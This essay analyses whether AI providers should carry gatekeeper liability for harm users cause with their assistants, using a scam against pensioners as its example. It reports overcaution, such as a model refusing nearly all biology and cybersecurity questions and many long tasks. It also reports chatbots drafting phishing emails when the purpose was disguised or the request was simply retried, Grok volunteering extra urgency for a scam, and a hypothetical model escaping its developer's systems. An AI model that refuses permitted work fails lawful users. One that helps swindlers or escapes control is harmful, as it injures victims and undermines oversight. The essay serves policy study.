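# Should AI providers be liable when users do harm with their assistants?

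## What is gatekeeper liability, and how could it apply to an AI assistant?

Gatekeeper liability is legal responsibility for wrongdoing that a person or company did not commit but could have stopped by refusing to help. Auditors are the usual example. A company that wants to sell shares using false accounts needs an auditor to sign them. An auditor who refuses stops the fraud, or at least forces the company to look for a less careful auditor. If the auditor signs and investors lose money, a gatekeeper rule lets the investors sue the auditor as well as the company. The same reasoning could apply to companies that sell AI assistants when a customer uses an assistant to harm someone else.

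The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) set out the general argument in *Gatekeepers*, asking when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor chiefly profit from, but might be able to prevent. His examples were the accountants and lawyers of fraudulent clients, and employers, whom legislators were then proposing to punish for hiring immigrants without permission to work. Employers count as gatekeepers because jobs are part of what makes unlawful immigration worthwhile, and an employer can decline to offer one. *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers*, a later article on immigration enforcement, describes the same mechanism, in which employers confirm a worker's status and so reduce the economic incentive to immigrate illegally.

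A gatekeeper holds something that the primary wrongdoer (the person who commits the harmful act) wants. Kraakman described its main tool in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998) as the power to withhold goods, services or other help. Partnoy pointed out in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001) that scholars have been less clear about what the "gate" is. In securities fraud, Kraakman meant the certification that the scheme needs to go ahead. An AI assistant's gate is the text, code or plan that the user asks for, not a certification. The difference matters because American law requires a listed company to get an accountant's signature on its annual report, but nothing requires a swindler to use an AI assistant.

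### An assistant, two users and several hundred letters

A provider is a company that develops an AI model and offers it to others, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT. A deployer builds a product on somebody else's model. For example, a software firm might pay to use a provider's model and sell financial advisers a letter-writing tool built on it. The user is whoever makes the request, either through a deployer's product or directly to the provider.

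Much research on AI safety pursues intent alignment, the aim that an AI system should try to do what its user or operator wants. An obedient assistant, built only to serve its user's wishes, would carry out instructions regardless of their effect on other people. Commercial assistants differ somewhat because their makers also train them to refuse some requests. Some legal scholars would go further and build law-following AI, which refuses to do what would be illegal for a human. The obedient assistant is still the right place to start because it shows what happens when no gatekeeper blocks harmful requests.

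Suppose a swindler gives an AI assistant a spreadsheet with the names, towns and former employers of several hundred pensioners, and asks for a letter to each of them offering a nonexistent bond with a high fixed return. The assistant writes each letter in a warm tone, mentions the pensioner's former employer, and closes with a telephone number. A genuine financial adviser then uploads a client list and asks for nearly the same letters about a real bond. The assistant writes those equally well.

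The two requests may differ only in a fact about the world that neither mentions. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) makes the same point about email. A malicious message can be identical in form to a legitimate one, so content alone does not generally reveal what the sender intends. The swindler's letters harm the pensioners who send money, whereas the adviser's letters harm nobody and may leave some recipients better off. A provider that refused both requests would therefore protect one group of pensioners but deny the other that possible benefit.

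The victims could first sue the swindler, if anyone can find him and he has money left. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof", and the threat of damages does little to deter him. The victims could also sue the companies that helped him unintentionally: the bank that received the payments, the deployer if there was one, and the provider. Legislators have mostly targeted the swindler. According to a Reuters investigation reprinted by Carrier Management (2025), Texas made it a crime to run financial scams with AI-generated media or phishing messages (messages that trick people into giving up money or information), but left the companies whose services produced the material free of liability.

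The example is realistic. The Reuters reporters got six leading chatbots to write fraudulent emails to older people, although the chatbots mostly refused when a request made its purpose plain. Heiding and Lermen then sent 268 chatbot-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link, though that doesn't mean they would have gone on to lose money. The rate may be high because the reporters had picked the nine most promising emails out of several dozen, or low because the volunteers knew they were in a study about email and may have been warier than usual. The trial included no emails written by people, so it provides no comparison with human swindlers. An earlier study led by Heiding found that ChatGPT's phishing emails could be as effective on university students as ones that people wrote. That suggests chatbots mainly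 lower a swindler's costs, since they can produce hundreds of different emails for almost nothing.

Three former forced labourers from scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they had routinely used ChatGPT to translate, role-play and write believable replies to victims. It is harder to say how much fraud involves AI. The FBI puts reported losses from investment fraud at $8.6 billion in 2025, more than from any other internet crime. It confirmed that AI played a role in $632 million of those losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The bureau also warned that its count of AI cases might be too low, which is likely because victims seldom know whether AI wrote the messages they received. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion to internet crime of all kinds that year, about 60% more than in 2024, according to AARP,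 an advocacy group for older people.

### How a provider can refuse

Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, told Reuters how chatbots generally handle requests. Filters check the request before it reaches the model. The model is trained to refuse harmful requests as well as to be helpful. More filters check the answer before it reaches the user. With the pensioner letters, the first filters do little unless the swindler states his purpose openly. The model can detect other signs of fraud, such as a promised return higher than any legitimate bond pays, and the last filters can detect the same promise in the finished letters.

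An AI provider could also check the customer instead of the text, as banks do before they open an account. For instance, it could ask anyone who wants investment letters in bulk for an adviser's registration number. This might distinguish an adviser from a swindler who writes the same things, though the adviser would lose some time and privacy. A provider can also close accounts. Anthropic told Reuters that it had caught scammers using its assistant, Claude, and banned them, and OpenAI said that its investigators watch for abuse and cut off violators. Closing an account usually comes too late to stop the first batch of letters, but it may prevent the second unless the swindler opens another account.

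A gatekeeper's refusal does more damage to someone who can't easily go elsewhere. *The New Gatekeepers*, an article on large companies that regulators have enlisted to police other businesses, contrasts these companies with auditors. An auditor's client can respond to a refusal by taking its business elsewhere. A small firm that depends on a technology giant often cannot, so the giant's threat to stop dealing with it can be devastating. An AI provider has something like this power over a deployer whose whole product runs on its model. It has much less power over a swindler, who can try a competitor's assistant or an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse some requests, at least at first, but its developer no longer sees the requests and has no account to close.

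### What sets gatekeeper liability apart

The swindler would still be liable if the provider also had to pay. Kraakman presents this kind of liability as a supplement to punishing the primary wrongdoer. It enlists the wrongdoer's associates and business contacts as "cops on the beat", an image he credited to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Kraakman also set out conditions that determine whether the supplement is worthwhile, including how easily a wrongdoer can find a less scrupulous helper.

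Gatekeeper liability also differs from vicarious liability, an employer's liability for its staff. A delivery firm is liable when its driver carelessly runs over a pedestrian on the job, however well it chose and trained the driver. In Kraakman's account, the firm is treated as if it were the driver because it has a legal right to direct the driver, who acts at least partly for the firm's benefit. An employer who checks a worker's immigration papers is in a different position, since the purpose of that rule is to make the employer refuse to hire people who may not legally work. An AI provider does not direct its users, and they do not work for it. If anything resembles an employee, it is the assistant, and the user who instructs it would then be in the employer's position.

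A duty to report requires a provider to pass on information but may let it keep serving the user. Under such a duty alone, a provider could let its assistant write a swindler's letters, so long as it told the authorities what it suspected. Banks must do more than report. *Banks*, a brochure from the Belgian banking federation Febelfin, lists identity checks and continuing vigilance over transactions alongside an obligation to report suspected money laundering. Gadinis notes in *Collaborative Gatekeepers* that banks must report even suspicions that fall far short of proving anything illegal, and that regulators can keep the report anonymous to protect the bank's relationship with a client who turns out to be honest.

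### Strict liability, negligence and knowledge

A legislator who wanted to make providers liable would still have to decide how much fault to require. Under strict liability, care is no defence. The pensioners would have to show that the assistant wrote the letters and that they lost money as a result, but not that the provider's filters were poor. Strict liability can be limited to part of the loss. Partnoy proposed that banks, accountants and law firms involved in a share issue should give up the defence that they had investigated properly, and in return could limit their liability in advance to a percentage, say ten percent, of whatever the issuer paid out for fraud. The scheme would need changing before it helped the pensioners, because if the swindler had no money to pay them, the provider would owe them nothing either.

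Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the harm. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) notes that lawsuits over injuries from software normally allege negligence, and that causation may depend on whether the system recommends an action or takes one itself. The assistant in the example does not quite do either, because it writes the letters and the swindler posts them. A court would have to decide what precautions a reasonable provider would take over investment letters written in bulk, and whether those precautions would have stopped the swindler's letters.

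The third possibility is to make liability depend on knowledge. Hu (2021), in *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse*, proposes that ordinary people who hold personal data should have to take reasonable preventive steps once they are aware of facts indicating that the person asking for the data is highly likely to misuse it. Under a similar rule for AI, the provider would owe the pensioners nothing until something pointed to the swindler, such as a complaint from a recipient or his own remark that the bond is invented. Such a rule spares the adviser, but it has a known weakness. Gadinis argues that financial firms facing liability for what they knew or carelessly missed try to avoid it by ignoring warning signs. One answer is constructive knowledge, which treats people as knowing what they ought to have known. *Operational Agency* (2026) would apply it to any risk identified in an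 AI system's logs or its developer's internal assessments. That would make recorded warnings harder to ignore, but it would also give developers a reason to keep fewer records.

### Misuse and malfunction

In the example, the assistant worked properly. It understood the request, did the job well and left its user satisfied. The case would be different if an honest adviser asked for letters about a real bond, the assistant invented a guarantee that the bond does not carry, and pensioners invested because of it. They might lose just as much, but the cause would be a malfunction, and the adviser would have a complaint against the provider too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws a similar line in its proposal to protect AI developers from some lawsuits. The protection would cover only harm from users' misuse, so it would not apply if, for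 example, a model copied itself out of its developer's secure systems and injured people on its own.

Harm to the user is also a separate matter. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) records lawsuits by families who allege that AI assistants contributed to serious harms and deaths. Where the person who died was the assistant's user, the provider had no outside wrongdoer to turn away, and the dispute is about what a company owes its customers.

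Misuse and malfunction are not always easy to tell apart. In the Reuters tests, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, suggested making a fraudulent pitch more urgent without being asked. The suggestion still served the user's purpose, so it belongs with misuse. Lawyers can also describe a single event as both misuse and malfunction. *Operational Agency* points out that a manufacturer's duty of care includes designing against reasonably foreseeable misuse. On that view, an assistant that writes whatever a swindler wants has a defective design, even if it writes well.

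The question about gatekeeper liability is therefore whether a provider should pay when its assistant did what the user wanted, the user harmed a third person, and the provider could have prevented the harm by refusing. This is narrower than whether AI companies should pay for the harm their products do. Customers already give a provider good reason to fix malfunctions, because an adviser who finds invented guarantees in the assistant's letters will cancel the subscription. But a swindler who uses the assistant to defraud pensioners has no such complaint, and the pensioners can't cancel because they were never customers.

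## When does economic theory favour making a third party liable?

The economic theory of deterrence starts with the person who does the harm. If a swindler had to pay for every loss he caused, he would have nothing to gain from fraud, and the law could ignore the company whose assistant wrote his letters. Making that company pay is a fallback, and it has costs of its own. Kraakman argued that it makes sense only when four conditions hold:

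- Penalties that the state can realistically impose do not deter enough wrongdoers.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to stop them.
- The gatekeeper can reliably prevent the misconduct, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other helpers the market offers.
- Legal rules can lead the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Hu, who applies the same ideas to personal data, adds that gatekeeper duties are most useful when the wrongdoing is intentional or reckless and likely to cause serious harm.

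### Wrongdoers whom the law cannot reach

*Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) uses a retailer's delivery van to explain why the case for third-party liability depends on whether the wrongdoer can be identified and can pay. If the driver is easy to identify and can pay for any accident he causes, the law has little need to make the retailer liable as well, because the two can divide the responsibility in his contract. For example, if a morning inspection of the van would prevent accidents cheaply, the driver will bargain for one, since he would otherwise pay for the accidents. But if he has no money, victims can't collect damages from him, so the retailer can save money by leaving the liability with him. A similar problem arises when witnesses can identify the company's van but not its driver.

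Lichtman and Posner wanted internet service providers to take some responsibility for the computer viruses that their subscribers spread. The people who write viruses usually hide their identities, and by some estimates the worst viruses have cost billions of dollars, far more than an individual could repay. Prison may not be an adequate substitute for damages. When the police catch few offenders, sentences have to be very long to deter the rest, and juries may be unwilling to impose them for non-violent crimes. An offender who already faces a very long sentence also has no reason to limit the damage.

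The pensioners' swindler fits this description. By contrast, victims of a large bank that used an assistant to write misleading letters could find the bank and collect what it owed them, so they would have much less need to sue the AI provider. Lichtman and Posner also discuss a case in between, a grandmother who installs whatever a website offers her and so helps a virus to spread. She could probably pay for her small share of the damage, but suing thousands of people like her might cost more than it recovered.

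Police work also affects how hard gatekeepers try. Huang (2023), in *An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior*, points out that rigorous enforcement leaves fewer wrongdoers at large, so gatekeepers worry less about liability and may check less. If a government lengthens sentences for fraud but investigates fewer cases, fewer frauds come to light and gatekeepers are less likely to have to pay. Gatekeepers whose job is to refuse suspicious clients then also have less reason to refuse them. Gatekeeper liability cannot fully make up for weak policing, because somebody still has to uncover the fraud before a victim can sue.

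### Gatekeepers with too little reason of their own

If gatekeepers already stop all the harm worth stopping, making them liable adds little besides legal costs. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that American courts and legislators too readily assumed this was the case when they shielded online platforms from most liability. They distinguish participants, who can leave a platform that harms them but often know too little about the risks to do so, from bystanders, who have no business to withdraw. They cite a formal model by Spier and the economist Xinyu Hua in which a platform has no financial incentive to avoid harming people outside its network. Platforms can also profit from bad actors who pay fees or hold other users' attention.

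The pensioners are bystanders, but an AI provider still has some reason to turn the swindler away, since news of the fraud could put off honest customers or lead to regulation. Kraakman's condition can be met even when such incentives exist, as long as they are too weak.

Scholars have disagreed about whether this condition holds for internet security. Mann and Belzley, in *The promise of Internet intermediary liability*, thought that liability for viruses, phishing and hacking was less likely to help than liability for other online misconduct, because market incentives already led companies to work hard on security. A Mercatus Center working paper replied similarly to Lichtman and Posner. According to its summary on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2012), internet service providers had developed informal rules among themselves for preventing and punishing damage from malicious software,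 and for compensating those harmed. But viruses also spoil the service these companies sell, so their customers complain, whereas a fraudulent letter to a pensioner doesn't make an AI assistant any worse for its other users.

### Gatekeepers who can detect and prevent the harm

Lawyers and economists call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the "least cost avoider". Mann and Belzley argue that the internet has made intermediaries more likely to fill this role. Users are more anonymous and so harder for victims to sue, while intermediaries are usually easy to identify and can monitor users more cheaply than before. Payment companies are especially effective gatekeepers because there are only a few of them, and an illegal business that loses one cannot easily find another. Networks where people exchange files directly are much harder to control because fewer intermediaries are in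 a position to refuse service.

If a gatekeeper has to pay for harm it cannot prevent, liability works like a tax. Lichtman and Posner see some merit in this. A retailer whose drivers are already as careful as they can be would charge more for deliveries and make fewer of them, so there would be fewer accidents. Similarly, higher damages for a less secure operating system would raise its price and move some customers to a safer one. But Lichtman and Posner would hesitate to make internet service providers liable for this reason alone, because each new subscriber also benefits other people. Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, assumes that provider liability is meant to stop misconduct, not to shrink the service. On that assumption, providers shouldn't pay for harm they could not have prevented.

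A third party's ability to detect misconduct is not enough to justify making it liable. A telephone company could find many crank callers by studying calling patterns, but Lichtman and Posner think this would intrude on privacy and interrupt too many legitimate calls to be worthwhile. Hamdani notes that a high cost of checking does not rule out liability, because a company can pay damages instead when checking would cost more. The company would then compensate victims without preventing the misconduct.

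Some gatekeepers may also set up their business so that they cannot control what their customers or staff do. Lichtman and Posner would be reluctant to accept this lack of control as an excuse, and they compare it to taxi firms registering each cab as a separate company.

### Why full damages lead to too many refusals

Hamdani assumed that internet service providers should carry some liability and asked what form it should take. He argued that a gatekeeper liable for the full harm refuses too much, because it bears all of the harm but receives only part of the benefit. One of his examples is Yale University, which the rock group Metallica sued in April 2000 because students were using its network to copy music through Napster, a file-sharing service. Yale then blocked Napster, giving up very little itself, while its students lost access to any lawful files along with the rest.

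A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. The figures are illustrative and are not estimates for any real assistant. Suppose that meeting a request for investment letters creates a benefit, B, of $1 for everyone concerned. The provider earns a share of it, s, which is 20% after its running costs. The chance that the request leads to harm, given everything the provider can tell about it, is p. The harm, H, would be $10,000. Society does better to refuse the request when the expected harm exceeds the benefit:

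pH > B

With these figures, society should refuse when the chance of harm is above 1 in 10,000. The provider makes a different comparison. It gives up sB if it refuses, and it expects to pay pL if it complies, where L is the damages it would owe. It refuses when:

pL > sB

If the provider owes full damages and can pay them, L is $10,000 and it refuses whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 50,000. A request with a 1 in 20,000 chance of harm has an expected harm of 50 cents and a benefit of $1, so society gains if the assistant writes the letters. But the provider would earn 20 cents and expect to pay 50 cents in damages, so it refuses. With no liability, L would be zero and the provider would never refuse, even if the fraud were obvious.

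Damages of sH, or $2,000, would bring the provider's threshold back to 1 in 10,000, because the provider would then bear the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit. But a pensioner who lost $10,000 would recover only $2,000 from the provider, and probably nothing from a swindler who couldn't pay a judgment. A legislator who relies on damages alone therefore has to choose between compensating victims in full and protecting lawful users from needless refusals.

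Reduced damages also work only if the provider loses something each time it refuses. Hamdani contrasts auction sites, which take a percentage of each sale, with web hosts, which store customers' websites for a fixed fee. A host loses nothing by deleting one photograph, so s is zero in the calculation, and even a small penalty will lead the host to delete anything suspicious until customers begin to leave. A provider that sells its assistant by monthly subscription is in much the same position, but one that charges deployers for each piece of text the model writes loses some income with every refusal.

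Hamdani's own example is a choice between two filters for a website with 100 photographs, ten of which infringe copyright. Each photograph is worth 200 to the site's owner, and each infringement does 1,000 of harm. The filters cost the same to run. The more careful one finds five of the infringing photographs and makes no mistakes, while the more aggressive one finds six but also removes nine lawful photographs. The aggressive filter prevents an extra 1,000 of harm by removing ten more photographs, which were worth 2,000 to the owner. An owner who ran the site herself and faced full liability would choose the careful filter, but a host on a fixed fee would choose the aggressive one because it doesn't bear the loss of the photographs.

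Hamdani then supposes that the host receives 10% of the site's revenue, and calculates that a penalty of no more than 200 would stop it from preferring the aggressive filter. But he compares only the two filters, and with these figures the host would do better with no filter. Without one, it would break even, earning 20 from each photograph and expecting to pay 20 in penalties. With the careful filter, it would lose 11 on each, since it would pay the whole cost of filtering but only a fifth of the harm. The same problem would arise with the $2,000 damages for an AI provider. The damages would correct the provider's decision about which requests to refuse, but the provider would still value a more accurate fraud detector at only a fifth of its value to society.

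### Can prices make up the difference?

In principle, the host and the site's owner could agree to use the careful filter. For each photograph, the owner would gain 20 and the host's expected costs would rise by 10, so she could pay the host to switch and still gain. Hamdani gives several reasons why such agreements are difficult. Customers often cannot see how a company filters. Microsoft's Hotmail blocked some outgoing messages for months before users learned that this was deliberate. A company that promised to check lightly would also give future claimants evidence against it. Competition helps a little, but most customers choose a service for its price and quality, and a company known for light checks may attract wrongdoers.

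Lichtman and Posner think Hamdani misdescribed the problem, which they argue is that a sale can benefit people other than the buyer and seller. Sellers often receive less than their product is worth to the buyer, but if only the buyer stood to lose from a refusal, the seller could raise its price and accept more risk.

Suppose the $1 of benefit from the letters consists of 20 cents for the provider, 50 cents for the user and 30 cents for other people, such as the recipients of a genuine offer. The user would pay up to 70 cents for the letters. When the chance of harm is 1 in 20,000, the provider can cover its expected damages of 50 cents by charging more. When the chance is 1 in 12,500, the expected damages are 80 cents. Society would still gain from the letters, but the user won't pay enough to cover the damages, so the provider refuses. On these figures, Lichtman and Posner are right that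 higher prices could prevent some unnecessary refusals, but only if the provider can adjust its price to the risk.

For the rest, they would subsidise the service and keep the liability. Restaurants bring customers to nearby shops, but cities don't reward them by suspending the health code. In theory, full damages plus a subsidy of 80 cents for each request served would give the provider the right incentives and fully compensate victims. But the government would have to know what each request was worth to other people, and anyone could send worthless requests to collect the subsidy. Lichtman and Posner suggested tax relief based on the number of subscribers, which would be easier to run but would have little effect on a provider's decision about a single suspicious request.

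In a later article, *Gatekeeper Liability*, Hamdani (2003) argues that when some clients are law-abiding and others are not, the higher fees that liable gatekeepers charge may drive away only the law-abiding ones. An extra $50 a month would matter little to a swindler who expected to take thousands from pensioners, but it might persuade an honest adviser to write letters without an AI assistant. Lichtman and Posner expected the opposite effect, because internet service providers would charge risky users more and offer lower prices to users who could show that they were safe. Which effect is stronger depends on how well the gatekeeper can distinguish risky customers from safe ones. Hamdani accepts that liability also gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor their customers more closely.

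According to Spier and Van Loo, legislators have worried most that liability might prevent innovation, though economists have given this little attention in their models of platform liability. Spier and Van Loo argue that liability does not always discourage innovation. One study they cite, by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, found that high liability on average encouraged innovation in medical devices more than it discouraged it, because it increased demand for new technology. Liability could similarly increase demand for better fraud detection, but the finding is weaker evidence of how it would affect assistants in general.

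### What if refused users go elsewhere?

The calculation so far assumes that a refusal prevents the harm. But Huang points out that a strict gatekeeper may only divert wrongdoers to other gatekeepers. For example, when big banks turn away customers they suspect of money laundering, those customers may go to smaller money-service firms.

Suppose that 90% of the wrongdoers whom a provider refuses get the same help elsewhere. A refusal then prevents only a tenth of the expected harm, so refusing is better for society when 0.1pH is greater than B. The threshold for p rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. But lawful users can switch too, so a mistaken refusal does less harm. If 90% of them find help elsewhere, the threshold returns to 1 in 10,000. These percentages are also illustrative.

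| Refused wrongdoers who get help elsewhere | Refused lawful users who get help elsewhere | Society should refuse when the chance of harm exceeds | Damages that would give the provider the same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 in 10,000 | $2,000 |
| 90% | 0% | 1 in 1,000 | $200 |
| 90% | 50% | 1 in 2,000 | $400 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | $2,000 |

The case for liability is weaker when wrongdoers switch to another assistant more readily than lawful users do. That seems likely where the wrongdoer has a lot to gain. A swindler who hopes to take thousands of dollars may try several assistants, while an adviser who would save only an hour may give up after one refusal. The difference would be smaller if lawful users already had accounts with several providers.

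A liable provider avoids the expected damages by refusing a swindler, even if a competitor then writes his letters, so it has no reason to take this substitution into account. Huang calls this social waste, because gatekeepers spend money on pushing wrongdoers towards one another. If the law covered every provider, fewer refused wrongdoers would find help.

Some providers would probably remain out of reach, however. Lichtman and Posner imagined a world in which 199 countries regulated their internet service providers well and one did not regulate them at all, so criminals anywhere could route their attacks through it. They argued that service providers in the other countries could still detect some of the attacks as they arrived, and that governments could put pressure on the country without rules. Service providers can detect a virus early because it has to pass through their networks to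 reach its victims, but a letter written by a foreign assistant can reach a pensioner by post without any domestic AI provider handling it.

### Is it better than direct liability?

A more basic difficulty, according to the legal scholar Andrew Tuch, is that supporters of gatekeeper liability have to show that it works better than holding individual wrongdoers, or the firms behind them, directly liable. He argues that this depends on many complex conditions that are hard to establish, perhaps impossible to the satisfaction of people who oppose new liability. The threshold calculation is also hard to apply, because a legislator would not know what share of the benefit goes to providers or how many refused users go elsewhere. The table shows that the second unknown alone could change the right damages tenfold.

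Tuch still regards gatekeeper liability as one of the most widely used ways to control corporate wrongdoing. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), a summary of his work for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, lists its recognised flaws. Gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing, and they depend for their income on the clients they are supposed to check. Large transactions also involve several gatekeepers, who may leave some risks unchecked and duplicate work on others. If the fraud against the pensioners involved an AI provider, a deployer, a bank and a telephone company, each might assume that another had checked the swindler, or all four might ask the honest adviser for the same proof of registration.

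## Can AI providers detect and prevent harmful use?

Much of the evidence on Kraakman's four conditions comes from AI providers themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports about users they caught misusing their models. The reports are detailed, but they cover only the misuse each company found and chose to describe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents its cases as the most notable, not as typical. Such cases are therefore better evidence of how misuse happens than of how common it is.

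### Can the law reach the users?

Most of the users in these reports would be hard to sue. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating agency for young men in Indonesia and probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. To sue anyone, a victim would have had to get past a chatbot receptionist and a "mentor" on Telegram, then trace their supervisors in another country. A second network, also very likely in Cambodia, invented at least six law firms that offered to recover fraud victims' money. The FBI warned that this scheme preyed particularly on the elderly.

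State employees are also out of reach, because their own governments are unlikely to punish them. Anthropic's cases include a Russian espionage group, a Chinese police unit that monitored dissidents, and two units tied to Iranian security agencies. People who run influence campaigns also conceal their identities. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a supposedly Israeli think tank that used the names of real researchers.

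Some wrongdoers conceal their identity by using other customers' credentials. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist spent a month using Claude to attack European political parties and news outlets, with access only through stolen API keys (the codes that let a customer's software use a model). Anthropic's records would have linked the attacks to the keys' owners.

But some users are easier to hold responsible. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, an advertising agency in France. A French court could hold the agency liable for the articles, so there is less need to hold Anthropic liable for them. There is also less need for provider liability when someone uses an assistant to write threats to a neighbour, because the police can probably find the sender without the provider's help. Kraakman's first condition therefore holds for organised fraud and hacking from abroad,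 but not for all misuse.

### Do providers already have enough reason to act?

Providers already do a good deal voluntarily to prevent harmful use. Their usage policies prohibit fraud, and they pay investigators to look for it. By late 2025 OpenAI had reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks, according to Heiding and Lermen. Anthropic has also given up sales by delaying a model's general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company at first let only a handful of organisations use Mythos because it considered no existing safeguards sufficient. It released a public version with new safeguards less than three months later.

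Competition can discourage providers from restricting harmful use. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting users. Willner, who once led OpenAI's trust and safety team, said that companies balance refusing too much against refusing too little to stay competitive. Bad publicity can prompt fixes. Carrier Management reported that Google retrained its Gemini chatbot after Reuters showed the company how Gemini had helped with a test scam. But providers cannot rely on reporters to find every weakness, and victims rarely know whether a swindler used an assistant, or which one.

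A provider has a stronger reason to look for misuse that hurts its own business than for misuse that hurts only outsiders. Part of Anthropic's report covers rivals who train their models on Claude's answers without permission, which it calls illicit distillation. It counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 in a campaign it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba. Stolen API keys also harm paying customers, who may be billed for the thief's use. Scam victims, by contrast, usually have no contract with the provider whose assistant wrote the messages that deceived them.

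Heiding and Lermen consider companies' voluntary efforts too inconsistent. They suggest that the law should require companies to monitor for misuse, and possibly make them liable for losses from inadequate safeguards. Without liability, providers seem to have the least incentive to prevent harms like fraud, where each loss is too small to damage their reputation. They may have more incentive to prevent biological weapons or large cyberattacks, which could cost them far more than one customer's fees.

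### How providers find misuse, and how late

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection software, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information as sources of leads. An investigation often starts with one suspicious request. In May 2026, for example, an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators then found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. In another case, a research group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner told Anthropic about an account that was writing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

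Whether a ban comes in time depends partly on how quickly the harm happens. Influence campaigns give providers some warning, because operators write the material before publishing it. LKM's websites had published at least 8,913 articles when Anthropic closed the account, but most had attracted little attention. Fraud is faster. A Chinese company used Claude to pose as more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, talking to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. In some of the hacking cases, the attackers went from first access to mass data theft within hours, so a review the next morning could have prevented only later attacks.

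A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired the rocket, and returned within hours to ask why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic's safeguards had blocked many of the group's requests, but the group still had open accounts after the test.

Google has information that most AI providers lack, because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins at other companies. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's work as well as activity in Gemini. In May 2026 Google said it had found an attacker with a "zero-day" exploit, which uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Google believes the attacker developed the exploit with AI and planned to use it widely, and that finding it may have prevented the attack.

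Dangerous accounts can be hard to identify. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse over a year and scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user, the model's contribution and the possible harm. A user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), and the number of attack techniques correlated only weakly with the total score (r = 0.27). What users asked for once they were inside a victim's network was a better warning sign. The 54 accounts that had used Claude to move between computers there had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

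In a sample of accounts banned by Anthropic, the proportion with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. Because the sample includes only banned accounts, it can't show how many others Anthropic missed.

### How often do safeguards fail?

To measure how often safeguards miss harmful requests, researchers must send requests they know are harmful. Heiding and Lermen tested six leading models from 2025 with 40 requests each, ten in each of four categories, and had another AI model judge the answers. Some requests stated a criminal purpose and others disguised it or left it out. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four models complied with at least 70% of the requests in one or more categories.

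With only ten requests in a category, one answer changes the rate by ten percentage points. Some requests were also ambiguous. One asked for a message from a grandchild in distress who needs money quickly, which a novelist or a real grandchild might want, so a model that writes it has not necessarily failed. But the test may understate the danger, because a user can ask again. Reuters found that Grok refused one request for a fraudulent email, then complied with the same request a few minutes later in a new chat. If a model refuses a harmful request 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who tries three times has about a 66% chance of getting help (1 − 0.7³).

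Newer models appear to do better, but providers can find it hard to reduce both missed harmful requests and needless refusals at once. Anthropic found that in cybersecurity coding tests, its Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. On a broader set of topics, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 still answered harmful requests safely at a high rate and had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models.

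Needless refusals were far more common in the fields that Anthropic considered most dangerous. When the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, detect a sensitive topic, a weaker model answers instead. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes requests the safeguards were right to stop. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an independent testing firm, found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The model refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks.

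These results are compatible because most people never ask an assistant about viruses or software flaws. The average user of Fable 5 would hardly have noticed the safeguards, while a biologist would have run into them constantly. Anthropic later said that Fable 5.1 gave fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Opus 5. It also said that it would keep blocking some harmless uses as a precaution.

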